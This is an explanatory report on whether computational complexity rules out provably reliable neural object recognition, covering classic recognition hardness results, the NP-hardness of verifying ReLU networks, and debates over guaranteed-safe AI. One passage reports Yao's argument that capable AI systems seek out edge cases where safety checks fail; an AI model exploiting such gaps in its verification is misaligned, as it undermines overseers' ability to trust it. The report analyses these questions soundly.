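# Whether computational complexity rules out provably reliable object recognition

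## The claim and the concepts behind it

Object recognition is the task of identifying and locating the objects in an image. Engineers now do it almost entirely with neural networks, programs with millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using labelled pictures. Formal verification, an older discipline, uses mathematical proof instead of trial runs to establish that a program or circuit does what its designers specified. Engineers have reason to want formally verified object recognition in cars, drones and robots that act on camera images. Some people take several theorems of computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, to suggest that this is impossible.

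*SMIRK*, by Socha, Borg and Henriksson, describes an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Its core parts are a radar, a single camera, a neural network of the YOLOv5 family and an anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car may not brake. If it mistakes a shadow for one, the car may brake hard in front of a lorry. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) provides a complete safety case for the learned component, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the component is acceptably safe. The safety case covers a deliberately minimal range of driving conditions and is not a mathematical proof.

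This report examines the claim that nobody can ever prove a learned object recogniser reliable, because the computations involved are intractable. On this view, formal verification cannot secure any system that depends on perception.

### What a recogniser computes

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A 640 by 640 pixel colour image has three brightness values per pixel, or 1,228,800 numbers in all. A recogniser is a trained neural network that takes such a list and returns either one label, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", or several labels with their positions in the image.

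Layers of simple units connect the list to the label. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a toy network with one input x and two ReLUs can compute max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). Its output is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger x, so its graph consists of three straight pieces.

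A ReLU network for images also computes a piecewise linear function, but in a million dimensions. Within any one piece, each unit stays either "on" or "off", so the whole network reduces to a single linear formula that is easy to analyse. The difficulty is the number of pieces. With 300 units there are 2^300 conceivable on/off patterns, roughly 10^90. Many of them occur for no input, but finding out which ones do is part of the work.

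Image networks trained in the ordinary way are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's label. Someone who knows the network can often turn a picture into one.

### Hard problems and quick checks

Complexity theory is the study of how the work of solving a problem grows with the size n of the input. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps no larger than a fixed power of n. For example, the problem of deciding whether a road map contains a route from one town to another is in P. A program can follow roads outwards from the first town, marking each town it reaches, and it never needs to follow a road more than twice.

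NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates, which are pieces of evidence that a program can check quickly and that settle the question if the check succeeds. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) uses the example of Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. (Strictly, the class concerns puzzles of every size, not just nine by nine.) coNP is the class whose no-answers have certificates. The standard example is tautology, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true whatever values its variables take. "A or not A" is always true, but "A or B" is not, and the certificate is the assignment that makes both A and B false. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate for yes-answers that works in general, and the obvious method, trying every assignment, takes about 10^15 trials for a formula with 50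 variables.

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction quickly translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, Sudoku reduces to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true. The translation uses 729 variables, each standing for a statement such as "the cell in row 3, column 5 holds a 7", and a formula that fixes the given digits and forbids empty cells, double entries and repeated digits. This formula can be satisfied exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast program for satisfiability would therefore also solve Sudoku quickly, so satisfiability is at least as hard as Sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and coNP-complete if it is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it.

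One question about a recogniser is whether any image within a given distance of a particular image receives a different label. This question is in NP because such an image is a certificate for yes, which one run of the network can check. For ReLU networks the question is also NP-hard, by a reduction from satisfiability. The opposite question, whether all images within that distance receive the same label, is a coNP problem.

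All of these hardness results assume that P ≠ NP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published proofs of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how much computation it takes to evaluate polynomials. These proofs do not by themselves show that P ≠ NP (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). The Oxford computer scientist Varun Kanade thinks they may bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that it will probably take new methods (RBC-Ukraine, *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*). A proof that P = NP might change little in practice, since it need not provide an algorithm fast enough to use.

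NP-hardness is also a worst-case property. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance, but a particular instance may still be easy. For example, very large Sudokus can be too hard for any known program, yet people regularly solve the ones in newspapers.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a given network. The property is given as a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "don't know" to everything is sound. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network. Designers can keep soundness and give up either speed or completeness, and both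 kinds of tool exist.

Soundness is a property of an algorithm, and the code that implements the algorithm may not be sound. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system with a neural network inside, notes that SMT solvers, the general-purpose logic engines that some verifiers rely on, generally lack a proof of their own soundness. A bug in the solver could invalidate the verifier's result.

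### Four meanings of "provably reliable"

People who argue over whether a recogniser can be proved reliable often have different properties in mind. The most modest is local robustness. If f(x) is the label that the network gives to image x, the network is locally robust at x when f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within a distance ε of x, called the perturbation radius. The distance is commonly the largest change to any single brightness value. If ε is two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each brightness value can take up to five settings, and even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, with its 3,072 values, has about 10^2147 permitted variants. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to cover them all together. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust, so researchers normally also check that the label at x is right. The proof covers only the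 listed images and their close neighbours, and new images from the camera may fall outside it.

Correctness on every image of a kind is much closer to what a layperson would understand by "provably reliable object recognition". For example, the recogniser would have to give the right answer for every picture that a particular camera could take of a street in daylight with a pedestrian less than 50 metres away. Proving this requires a mathematical description of the set of pictures and of the right answer for each, but nobody has defined "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

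A bound on the error rate is a statistical guarantee that the probability of mislabelling an image drawn at random from a stated source is at most p, based on a test with at most a small chance of leading to a false conclusion. If a recogniser labels 3,000 independently drawn images without a mistake, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in a thousand, since a recogniser with a higher error rate would pass that test less than one time in twenty. The guarantee allows some errors, and it no longer holds if the source changes, for instance if snow starts to appear in the images.

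The public ultimately cares whether the car hits anyone. That depends on the speed, the brakes and the control program as much as on the network, and it has no simple relation to the error rate per image. A camera takes many frames a second. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may do no harm, but missing the same pedestrian for two seconds may be fatal, and a count of wrong frames does not distinguish scattered single misses from one long run of them. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* notes that the link between a system's safety requirements and the detailed requirements on its learned component is not always obvious.

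### The argument in four premises

The claim about vision has no standard text that one could quote and criticise. What follows is a reconstruction, which tries to supply whatever the conclusion needs:

1. Recognising objects, learning a recogniser that resists small changes to the image, or verifying a trained recogniser is computationally intractable.
2. This hardness, which the theorems establish for the worst case, reaches the networks that people build.
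3. Nothing weaker than an exact proof will do.
4. Someone can write down the property to prove.

Therefore nobody can ever prove a learned recogniser reliable.

Premise 1 combines the problems of recognising objects, learning to recognise them, and checking a recogniser. If recognition were intractable, no fast program could get every case right, however it was made. If only learning were intractable, a good recogniser might exist, but training might never find it. If only checking were intractable, engineers could have a good recogniser in the car and be unable to tell that it was good. The evidence here consists of theorems, and each theorem's relevance depends on how closely its problem resembles the one an engineer faces.

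More theorems of the same kind cannot establish premise 2, because these concern whole families of instances. Testing premise 2 requires experiments, above all on how often verifiers finish on trained image networks, and attempts to train networks that are easy to check. Premise 3 is partly a question about standards: whether a bound on the error rate is good enough for a brake, and whether one can prove the car safe even if its recogniser sometimes errs. The relevant evidence comes from statistical methods and proofs about whole systems.

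Premise 4 differs from the others because a proof of correctness is out of reach even if the premise is false. If no one can say in mathematical terms what counts as a correct answer about pedestrians, no one can prove that a system gives correct answers. Complexity theory is not the reason, though, since a problem must have a precise statement before it can have a complexity. A sceptic who rejects premise 4 but keeps the conclusion therefore needs another argument for it. There is also a risk of shifting between meanings of "reliable". Local robustness satisfies premise 4, and the hardness theorem for verification applies to it directly, but the conclusion is most alarming when "reliable" means correctness on all street scenes, or a car that does no harm.

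### Who argues in this way

*Proveably safe self driving cars*, a forum post, argues that one could prove, given explicit assumptions, that an autonomous car will not cause accidents. In the discussion below it, one commenter made a claim close to the one examined here, guessing that safety proofs beyond a reasonable scope would be impossible, or NP-hard or worse to find, and asked whether anyone knew of specific results. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich was just as pessimistic, but for reasons unrelated to computing time. He argued that a perception system has to notice when it meets something new, and that no one can guarantee that its learned representation separates the new from the familiar, so "safety in an open world cannot be proved". The post's author accepted that as a general statement, denied that it applied to the narrower goal of a car that does not cause accidents,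 and adopted Dietterich's suggestion to speak of provable safety "modulo assumptions".

That exchange was part of a wider dispute. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) had proposed pairing an AI system with a mathematical model of its environment, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system's outputs against both. Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification gives guarantees about fully specified systems of symbols, whereas the physical world has no such specification. He gave the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had verified properties of its onboard software but had proved nothing about the landing. He also understood the proponents to be promising failure rates of zero.

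The defenders rejected that last reading. Martinez Suñe answered that the specification may itself mention probabilities of harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the choice between certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy, because there are intermediate cases, such as a proof that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding a given temperature. The same post argued that a model of the world can support proofs without being exact, as long as everything it implies is true. For example, "the temperature stays below 50" can be accurate without giving the exact temperature. Others replied that engineers can design systems with verification in mind, which bears on premise 2.

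Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches reality. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* found the hope for useful approximations of that kind "risible". The two sides were disputing premises 3 and 4. Dickson's case rests on the quality of models and measurements, and would be the same if P equalled NP.

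A different literature relies on complexity and logic to seek general impossibility theorems for AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorted dozens of such results into five categories by mechanism, one of which is intractability, and concluded that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) argues that verifying a network's safety quickly becomes intractable as the network grows. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) explicitly addresses perception, and argues that a perception system should attach checkable evidence to each output because no fixed verifier can certify all valid behaviour of arbitrarily high complexity.

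Readers could easily mistake two of the general arguments for proofs of the claim about vision. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), a paper for the FORC 2026 conference, shows that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain. It is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

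The proof adapts arguments by Gödel and Turing. In its simplest form, it uses a program that asks the system whether the program itself always halts. The program loops forever if the system answers yes and stops at once otherwise. An accurate system can therefore never answer yes, so the program does stop. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit even for systems whose stated probabilities only need to be within 0.25 of the truth.

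They acknowledge that these are worst-case results and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. The instances that cause trouble contain a call to the system under study, which a photograph of a street does not. Nothing is undecidable for a fixed network and a finite set of digital images, because a program that compared every permitted variant would eventually finish. The only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

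One part of *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) concerns how much computation it takes to verify that a policy, meaning any rule that maps inputs to outputs, is safe. Yao proves that deciding whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. The reduction turns a logical formula into a policy that is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology, and a single harmful input is enough to certify that a policy is unsafe. The paper uses self-driving cars as a cautionary example because they face traffic laws, local customs and unpredictable situations, but the proof does not involve images.

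Yao extends the result to policies that may err occasionally, provided the tolerated error rate is below a threshold, and claims that one failure in a billion is below this threshold for any sufficiently complex system. But under the paper's own formula, the threshold shrinks exponentially as the system becomes more expressive. For a complex enough system, it drops below one in a billion, and the theorem no longer covers that standard.

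Yao responds to the objection that worst-case hardness may not matter in practice by arguing that capable AI systems seek out edge cases and that one failure could be catastrophic. This response confuses the worst input to a policy with the worst policy to check. It is reasonable to ask whether a given policy is harmless even on its worst input. But the coNP result is that no method can quickly answer that question for every policy, unless P equals NP. An adversary who searches for bad inputs to a particular network does not make that network hard to check.

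## Whether recognising objects is itself a hard computation

The theorems about recognition itself are the oldest support for premise 1. Most date from 1988 to 1992, when engineers usually used model-based recognition, in which the program has a library of geometric models of the objects that might appear. Each model lists an object's features, such as corners or straight edges, with their positions on the object. Given a list of features detected in a picture, the program must work out which features belong to which object, and where each object has to be for its features to appear there. On a packing line, for example, the program might store the corners of fifty machine parts and have to work out which parts, in which positions, produced the 200 corners in a photograph of a tray.

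### Explaining a whole picture

Shvaytser and Kulkarni, in *Computational Limitations of Model Based Recognition* (1991; journal version 1998), studied an idealised version of this problem, with no measurement noise and no object hiding another. Pictures and objects are sets of points. The problem is to decide whether the points of the picture can be divided into groups, with no point left over or used twice, so that each group is a shifted and rotated copy of a library object. They proved that this is NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard), even if every object has only three points. The proof needs six points per object if objects may also change in size, and twelve if a camera projects solid objects onto a flat picture.

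The proof is a reduction from a problem about sets. Suppose a teacher has to divide a class into groups of three, and only certain trios get along. Deciding whether a suitable division exists is NP-complete. A class of six pupils becomes a picture of six points on a line, with gaps of 37, 38, 39, 40 and 41 between neighbours. For m pupils, the gaps are m² + 1, m² + 2 and so on. These gaps ensure that no two pairs of points are the same distance apart. Each permitted trio becomes a library object. The trio of pupils 2, 4 and 5, for instance, becomes three points with gaps of 77 and 40, which f
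it the picture only on points 2, 4 and 5. The library can therefore explain the picture exactly when the teacher can divide the class.

A program can easily find where a single three-point object fits by comparing it with every trio of points in the picture. The hard part is choosing among overlapping candidates so that no points are left over. A picture of 30 points would contain ten such objects, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from a library of 100. This number grows very quickly with the size of the library. Shvaytser and Kulkarni describe the amount of computation as exponential in the size of the library, although P ≠ NP strictly implies only that it exceeds every polynomial.

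The hardness also depends on the objects being easy to confuse. Shvaytser and Kulkarni list several conditions that make the problem solvable in polynomial time. In one, the distance between any two points narrows the choice to at most two library objects. If three objects can share a distance, the problem is NP-complete again. In another, a small group of points always identifies a single object, as a fast method called geometric hashing assumes. A braking system also has the advantage that it doesn't have to explain every feature in the picture, so it can ignore the shop signs as long as it finds the pedestrian.

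### Finding one object in clutter

Looking for one known object can still be slow. Grimson (1988), in *The Combinatorics of Object Recognition in Cluttered Environments Using Constrained Search*, used a simple random model to estimate the expected work of a program already in use. Such an estimate is more informative about ordinary pictures than a worst case. The program goes through the edges in the picture one by one, pairing each with an edge of the object or with a wild card that means "not part of this object". After each new pairing, it checks that the distances and angles between the picture edges agree with those between the object edges paired with them. If they do not, it backs up and tries another pairing.

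If an object has four edges and a picture has six, three of which belong to the object, each picture edge can be paired with one of the four object edges or given a wild card. That makes 5^6 = 15,625 complete assignments. The geometric checks eliminate almost all of them, but replacing any of the three correct pairings with a wild card leaves pairings that still pass every check, so all 2^3 = 8 subsets of the right answer pass. Up to 21 assignments with only one pairing, a wrong one, also pass because there is no other pairing to compare it with. The number of subsets doubles with each additional visible edge of the object and reaches 131,072 with 17 visible edges.

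If every edge in the picture is known to belong to the object, the program needs no wild card, and a wrong pairing soon leads to a contradiction. Grimson showed that the expected work in this case is at most quadratic in the numbers of model and picture edges, if the measurements are accurate enough and the object has no symmetries. When the picture also contains edges from other things, the expected work is exponential in the number of edges in the correct interpretation.

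In *The Combinatorics of Heuristic Search Termination for Object Recognition in Cluttered Environments*, Grimson compared this analysis with a real image. The object had 20 features and the image had 35, of which 17 belonged to the object, allowing about 10^46 complete assignments. The full search examined about ten million nodes, or partial assignments. When Grimson let the program stop once it had matched 30% of the object's features, the median number of nodes fell to 2,689. Stopping early makes the expected work polynomial if there is little enough clutter relative to the size of the object. But the program may accept a chance resemblance, so the threshold must be high enough to make that unlikely.

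Even the exponential growth turned out to come from the search method. Cass (1990), in *Feature Matching for Object Localization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, pointed out that a program needs only the largest correct match, not all its subsets, and proposed searching through possible positions of the object instead of possible pairings. The position of a flat object is three numbers, two for the shift and one for the angle. Each pairing is compatible with some region of positions, and these regions overlap to divide the space of positions into patches. The same pairings hold throughout a patch, so a program only has to try one position in each. The number of patches grows roughly as the cube of the number of pairings, which is polynomial. Cass (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Object Recognition in the Presence of Clutter, Occlusion, and Uncertainty*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed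 to find every geometrically possible interpretation of the data in terms of the model.

Checking a picture against a library of models multiplies the work. Grimson (1990), in *The Effect of Indexing on the Complexity of Object Recognition*, found that constrained search needs exponential expected work to rule out each model that is absent from the picture. Running Cass's algorithm once per model would avoid this, and the total work would then grow only in proportion to the size of the library. So of the two hardness results about matching, only Shvaytser and Kulkarni's, which concerns the requirement to explain everything at once, cannot be avoided with a better algorithm.

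### Searching without knowing the target

Tsotsos (1989), in *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*, asked how hard it is to find a pattern in an image when a program can test whether a given set of pixels matches the pattern, but cannot use the pattern to decide which sets to test. Any set of pixels could be the right one, even if the pixels are scattered. Tsotsos proved that this problem is NP-complete in the size of the image. If the program can use the target to guide its search, the time grows only linearly with the number of items on display.

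Rensink (1989), in *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match*, stated the problem in a way that makes clear why it is hard. Each pixel has two numbers, one for how strongly it correlates with the pattern and one for how much it differs from it. The question is whether some set of pixels has a total correlation of at least one threshold and a total difference of at most another. This is the knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose items for a bag so that their total value is high enough and their total weight low enough.

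The knapsack problem is hard only when its numbers have very many digits. In a colour thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 255, a pixel can differ from the pattern by at most 765, and the whole image by at most 783,360. A program can go through the pixels one at a time and record, for each possible total difference, the highest correlation that any subset of the pixels so far can reach. That takes about 800 million simple steps, which a laptop can do in seconds, although the image has about 10^308 subsets of pixels. Rensink's version of the problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time in the number of pixels for ordinary digital images. It becomes NP-complete only if the measurements can have unlimited precision.

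Kube (1991) objected along these lines in *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*. In *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited*, Tsotsos (2017) accepted that the knapsack problem has efficient solutions in some circumstances, but replied that these solutions have no counterpart in the brain and do not match the time people take. That is a reasonable answer for human vision, but it does not help show that a computer cannot do the task.

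Tsotsos argued that the brain must be solving a different version of the problem, since people see without taking exponential time. He had already concluded in the 1989 paper that practical vision systems must give up some generality. For instance, most objects occupy one connected region of the image. If a system considers only compact regions, the number of candidates for an image of P pixels falls from 2^P to about P^1.5, or about 33,000 for the thumbnail. A system can also reduce computation by examining a coarse copy of the image first, attending only to relevant features and accepting an answer that is good enough. Modern image networks use some of these tricks too. Their early units typically each respond to a small patch, and later layers work at lower resolution.

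Experiments on line drawings support this. Kirousis and Papadimitriou (1988), in *The complexity of recognizing polyhedral scenes*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a drawing made of straight lines could show a set of opaque, flat-sided solids. The result surprised them because many programs did well at the task. In later experiments described in *Random Polyhedral Scenes* (2018), a blind search for a valid interpretation took exponential time even in the median case, so the difficulty was not confined to a few contrived drawings. Using knowledge of the task made the time linear.

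Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, nevertheless applied the old results to modern recognisers. They called the apparent solution of object recognition "only an illusion", arguing that current systems solve only small instances, and only within some error bounds. This is a fair description of the general problem. But a car's camera produces images of one fixed size, and its recogniser needs to handle streets, not arbitrary patterns. The hardness of the general problem does not settle how well a program can do on this narrower one.

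### Recognition without object models

In *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*, Yael Moses and Shimon Ullman proved that if a function assigns a number to every picture, and gives all views of any one object the same number, then it must give every picture the same number. Such a function would work for new objects without any adjustment, but it could not tell any two objects apart, however much computing time was available.

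In the proof, objects are sets of points in space. If two objects are identical except for one point, they produce the same picture when seen along the line through the two differing points, so the function must give both objects the same number. Moving one point at a time can turn any object into any other with the same number of points. A chair made of 100 points can therefore become a horse made of 100 points in at most 100 steps, and the function must give the same number to the object at every step.

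The conclusion holds even if the function is allowed to be wrong about each object from roughly 14% of viewing directions. It also holds if the picture includes brightness values, or if the objects are all close to some prototype, such as a typical face. Restricting the objects to mirror-symmetric ones does help, because the distances between matching left and right points keep the same ratios in every view, and a function can use those ratios to distinguish some objects.

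An infinitely fast computer would face the same limit, because the views do not contain the missing information. The limit does not apply to a recogniser that depends on the objects it has to tell apart, which Moses and Ullman count as model-based in a broad sense. A trained network is such a recogniser, since its weights depend on its training pictures. But if two different scenes produce exactly the same image, no recogniser can label both correctly from that image alone.

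### What carries over to trained networks

A trained recogniser passes the image through its layers once rather than searching through matchings, and the number of operations is fixed for a given image size. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), for example, describes a detector for pedestrians in crowds that has 2.53 million parameters and needs 5.5 billion arithmetic operations per image. The network performs as many operations on an empty street as on a packed one. The hardness of recognition therefore cannot show up as a long running time.

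Computational hardness could show up as errors. If a recognition task is NP-hard, networks whose size grows only polynomially with the image must get some images wrong. This requires a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because unlimited training could in principle store the results of a very long computation in the weights. Detectors make most of their mistakes in difficult scenes. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) reports that a YOLOv8-family network missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians in a standard set of street images, but only 3% of fully visible ones.

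Those misses are weak evidence of computational hardness, because hiding a pedestrian also removes information from the image. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) helps separate the two explanations. Three detectors of unrelated design looked for a named object in a cluttered scene. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of their confident detections landed on it. A fixed camera lost sight of the object as the clutter grew, but a camera that could move to a better position kept it in view. More computation on the fixed camera's image would not have recovered an object that was no longer visible in it.

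Wick's *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which every letter is in plain sight. Wick asked AI models that accept both images and text whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, the older models GPT-4o and o4-mini were right 50% and 54% of the time, about as good as guessing, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. These newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the amount of computation they do can vary. In a version with only black letters and no T present, GPT-5.5 wrote about 80 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for four letters and 422 for 32, or roughly 12 more per added letter. This is in line with the linear growth that Tsotsos proved for a known target. Claude Opus 4.8 was also right, but wrote only three or four tokens however many letters there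 were. The task produced errors in some models and longer reasoning in another, but nothing in the results suggests exponential growth.

Hardness could also limit the training data. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that if a yes-or-no task is NP-hard, any fast procedure for generating labelled examples draws them from an easier problem, unless NP = coNP. In Shvaytser and Kulkarni's problem, a program can easily produce pictures that the library explains, by placing objects and recording where it put them. Producing a representative set of pictures that the library cannot explain, with proof that it cannot, is much harder. A network trained on examples from the easier problem might do well in tests and still fail on the full problem.

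This is less of a worry for street photographs, because the labels come from people, who usually need only a moment to spot a pedestrian. A recogniser that agreed with them would be doing something that brains already do quickly. The other two computations in premise 1, learning a recogniser and checking one, could still be hard. Checking can take a lot of computation even though a single pass takes little, because a proof of local robustness has to cover every permitted variant of an image.

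## Why checking a trained network is NP-hard

### The problem a verifier has to solve

A verifier is given a network N with a single output number, a set X of permitted inputs and a threshold τ, and must decide whether N(x) ≤ τ for every x in X. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses this definition for the case where X is a box, meaning that each input number has its own lowest and highest permitted value. The network is unsafe if any x in the box gives an output above τ, and safe otherwise. The weights, the bounds of the box and the threshold are all fractions, so a computer can store them exactly.

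Local robustness fits this form. An image recogniser that chooses among labels usually computes a score for each and returns the label with the highest. Suppose a photograph scores 4.1 for "pedestrian" and 1.3 for "no pedestrian", and an engineer wants to know whether the label stays the same under every change of up to two brightness steps per value. Then X is the box of images whose brightness values all lie within two steps of the photograph's. N is the recogniser with a final step that subtracts the "pedestrian" score from the "no pedestrian" score, giving −2.8 for the photograph. If τ is 0 and ties count as "pedestrian", N is safe exactly when the recogniser is locally robust at that photograph.

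A recogniser with many labels needs extra units at the end of the network. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) adds one ReLU for each wrong label. Each ReLU outputs the amount by which that label's score exceeds the right label's, or zero if it doesn't. These outputs sum to zero exactly when no wrong label scores higher than the right one, so the threshold can again be 0.

The box also contains images with fractional brightness values, which no digital camera produces. A proof that the whole box is safe covers every digital image in it, but an "unsafe" verdict might depend on an image with fractional values.

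### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The usual proof that this problem is NP-hard is a reduction from 3-SAT, an NP-complete form of satisfiability. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", as in "A or B or not C". The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

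Soltanalian translates such a formula into a network with one input per variable and four ReLUs per clause. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The value of a literal is x if it is a variable with input x, and 1 − x if it is the negation of that variable. For a clause whose literals have the values a, b and c, the network computes

2/3 × [max(0, a − 1/2) + max(0, b − 1/2) + max(0, c − 1/2)] − max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − 1/3)

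and its output is the sum of these numbers over all clauses. The first three ReLUs each respond to one literal. The fourth, the overflow unit, compensates for clauses with more than one true literal.

Take the clause "A or B or not C" with A true, B false and C true. The literals have the values 1, 0 and 0. The first ReLU outputs 1/2, which the factor 2/3 turns into 1/3, and the next two output 0. The average of the three values is 1/3, so the overflow unit also outputs 0, and the clause contributes 1/3. If C becomes false, "not C" has the value 1 and adds another 1/3, but the average rises to 2/3 and the overflow unit takes 1/3 away again. The contribution depends only on how many literals are true:

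| True literals | Literal units add | Overflow unit subtracts | Clause contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

For inputs of 0 and 1, then, the network counts the satisfied clauses and divides by three.

The box also contains inputs such as 0.6, which stand for neither true nor false. The reduction would fail if such inputs could produce a higher output than every real assignment. Soltanalian proves that they cannot, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 (with 1/2 going up) never lowers the output. One can check this clause by clause. If a clause is false after rounding, its three values a, b and c were all at most 1/2 before. The literal units then output 0 and the overflow unit can only subtract, so the clause contributed at most 0. If a clause is true after rounding, it contributes 1/3, and it contributed no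 more than that before. No value exceeds 1, so 2/3 × max(0, a − 1/2) is at most a/3, and the three literal units together add at most the average of a, b and c. The overflow unit subtracts whatever part of that average exceeds 1/3, which leaves at most 1/3.

For example, three literals with the value 0.6 add 0.2 in total, and the overflow unit subtracts about 0.27, so the clause contributes about −0.07. After rounding, it contributes 1/3.

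The highest output anywhere in the box is therefore (m − u*)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u* is the fewest clauses that any assignment leaves false. Soltanalian also tested this identity on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. A general-purpose optimisation program found the same maxima, up to rounding errors of less than one part in a hundred trillion.

The last step is to choose the threshold τ = m/3 − 1/6. If the formula is satisfiable, u* is 0 and the output reaches m/3, which is above τ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output never exceeds m/3 − 1/3, which is below τ. The network is therefore unsafe exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network takes little time to write down, since a formula with 1,000 clauses needs only 4,000 ReLUs. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every other problem in NP. This makes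 deciding whether a network is unsafe NP-hard, and deciding whether it is safe coNP-hard.

### Eight clauses on three variables

A formula with three variables is small enough to check completely. It can have eight clauses that differ only in which variables are negated, from "A or B or C" to "not A or not B or not C". Every assignment makes exactly one of the eight false. For example, if A and C are true and B is false, the false clause is "not A or B or not C". So u* is 1, and the highest output of the corresponding network, which has 32 ReLUs, is 7/3.

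Replacing "A or B or C" with a second copy of "not A or B or C" raises the highest output to 8/3, because setting all three variables to false now satisfies every clause. The threshold for eight clauses is 8/3 − 1/6 = 5/2, so the original network is safe and the altered one is unsafe, although they differ in only two of their 32 ReLUs.

Entering three zeros and reading off 8/3 confirms that the altered network is unsafe. Confirming that the original is safe requires ruling out all eight assignments, for example by naming the false clause for each. That is easy for three variables, but with every known method, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables on some formulas.

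### How the theorem reached image labels

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the first proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof also uses 3-SAT, but with a simpler network. For each clause with literals a, b and c, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The formula is satisfiable if these values can add up to the number of clauses.

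That works for inputs of 0 and 1 but not for fractions. If all three inputs are 1/2, the literals in each of the eight clauses above add up to 1.5, every clause outputs 1, and the total is 8 even though no assignment satisfies the formula. Katz and colleagues recognized this problem and added two ReLUs per input, meant to exclude all values except those very close to 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange re-examined the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and in an extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They found that every input between 0 and 1 passes the test, so the additional ReLUs exclude none of them. Their repair uses two ReLUs to compute an input's distance from 1/2 and requires this distance to be exactly 1/2, which only 0 and 1 satisfy.

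The other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used an input that violates the specification as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange objected that such an input consists of real numbers, which might need an enormous number of digits, so they used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is a linear formula. Linear programming, an efficient method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then find a violating input with that pattern if there is one. This argument also shows that if any violating input exists, there is one with a manageable number of digits, so the original certificate works too.

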